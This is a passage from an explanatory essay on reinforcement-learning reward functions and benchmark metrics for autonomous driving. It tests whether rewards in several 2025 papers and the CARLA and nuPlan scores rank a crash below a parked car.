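The vision-language model's choices also become the preferences for step 2 in later rounds. The first round has no preferences, so the check can't filter anything out. Later rounds compare only behavior that earlier agents happened to show, and the preferences come from a model instead of the people the reward function should serve. Because their recordings vary in length and the races are very long, Ma and colleagues also compare the average reward per step instead of the returns used in the original coefficient. But if a reward function gives −1 per step to encourage speed, a fast lap and a slow lap both average −1, so the score doesn't distinguish them.

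*Orchestrate, Generate, Reflect* (Peng, Xie and colleagues, 2025) uses several vision-language models together to write reward functions and training schedules for city driving. The paper defines a good reward function as one that leads to a high rate of successful drives. By that measure, a crash and a parked car are equally bad, since neither car arrives. If the search selects reward functions by success rate alone, it does not favor those that rank a crash as worse than staying parked.

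*DriveMind* (Wasif, Moore and colleagues, 2025) uses a vision-language model to calculate part of the reward during the drive. The model compares an overhead image of the scene with descriptions of a bad and a good situation, such as "the car is about to crash" and "no collisions occur", and gives more reward the closer the image is to the good one. An auditor can't work out these returns from a formula, because they depend on a neural network's output for each image. The auditor could still do the ranking test, but would have to run recordings of a crash and a parked car through the model. A car parked on an empty street might score well, since it fits the description "no collisions occur".

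Wasif and colleagues judged the result by the trained agent's average speed, route completion, distance, speed at impact and success rate.

### Why researchers may skip the checks

Benchmarks give researchers little reason to examine their reward functions. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) covers around 100 peer-reviewed papers that use CARLA and lists success rate, collision rate, lane deviation and driving score as the most common measures. All four measure the trained agent's performance, so a team can report good results without comparing two returns.

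Some of these measures would fail the ranking test themselves. CARLA's driving score multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a penalty factor for each infraction. With a factor of 0.65, which *CaRL* uses as a typical value, a car that drives halfway, has one collision and goes no farther scores 50 × 0.65 = 32.5. It therefore ranks above a parked car, which scores 0. In nuPlan, a collision sets the score to zero, but the score also includes a factor for whether the car makes progress. If a parked car gets zero for that factor, it ties with the car that crashed.

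| Measure | Crash halfway | Parked car | Ranks the crash lower? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA driving score | 32.5 | 0 | No |
| nuPlan score | 0 | 0, if it counts as stuck | No |
| Success rate | 0% | 0% | No |
| Collision rate | 100% | 0% | Yes |

The collision rate ranks the pair correctly, but by itself it would give a perfect score to a car that never moves. Researchers usually report it with a measure of success and leave readers to weigh the two.

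Giving a parked car no credit is partly justified in a benchmark meant to test driving on drivable routes. But the choice affects how researchers design rewards. *CaRL* deliberately uses a reward function whose best policy is also the best under the driving score. On this benchmark, an agent that refuses a route because it is too dangerous would score lower than one that tries it and crashes halfway. A team that corrected its reward function to favor refusing over crashing could therefore drop in the rankings.

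Fixing the reward function can also make training harder, because the agent may learn to stay parked, and correcting that takes extra work. If the benchmark supplies the reward function, a team that changes it can no longer compare its returns with earlier results. The team could still warn readers by publishing the returns for a crash and a parked car under the original function.

Outsiders can do the arithmetic quickly only if the paper includes all the necessary details. Researchers checking their own reward functions already have any details the paper leaves out, so the checks take them little effort.

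Ma and colleagues had a practical reason to check rewards before training. Training a full-strength racing agent takes them about ten days on a high-end graphics processor and a dozen PlayStation 4 consoles. Even their shorter trial runs take about two days per reward function, so the score saves that much machine time for each bad candidate it removes.
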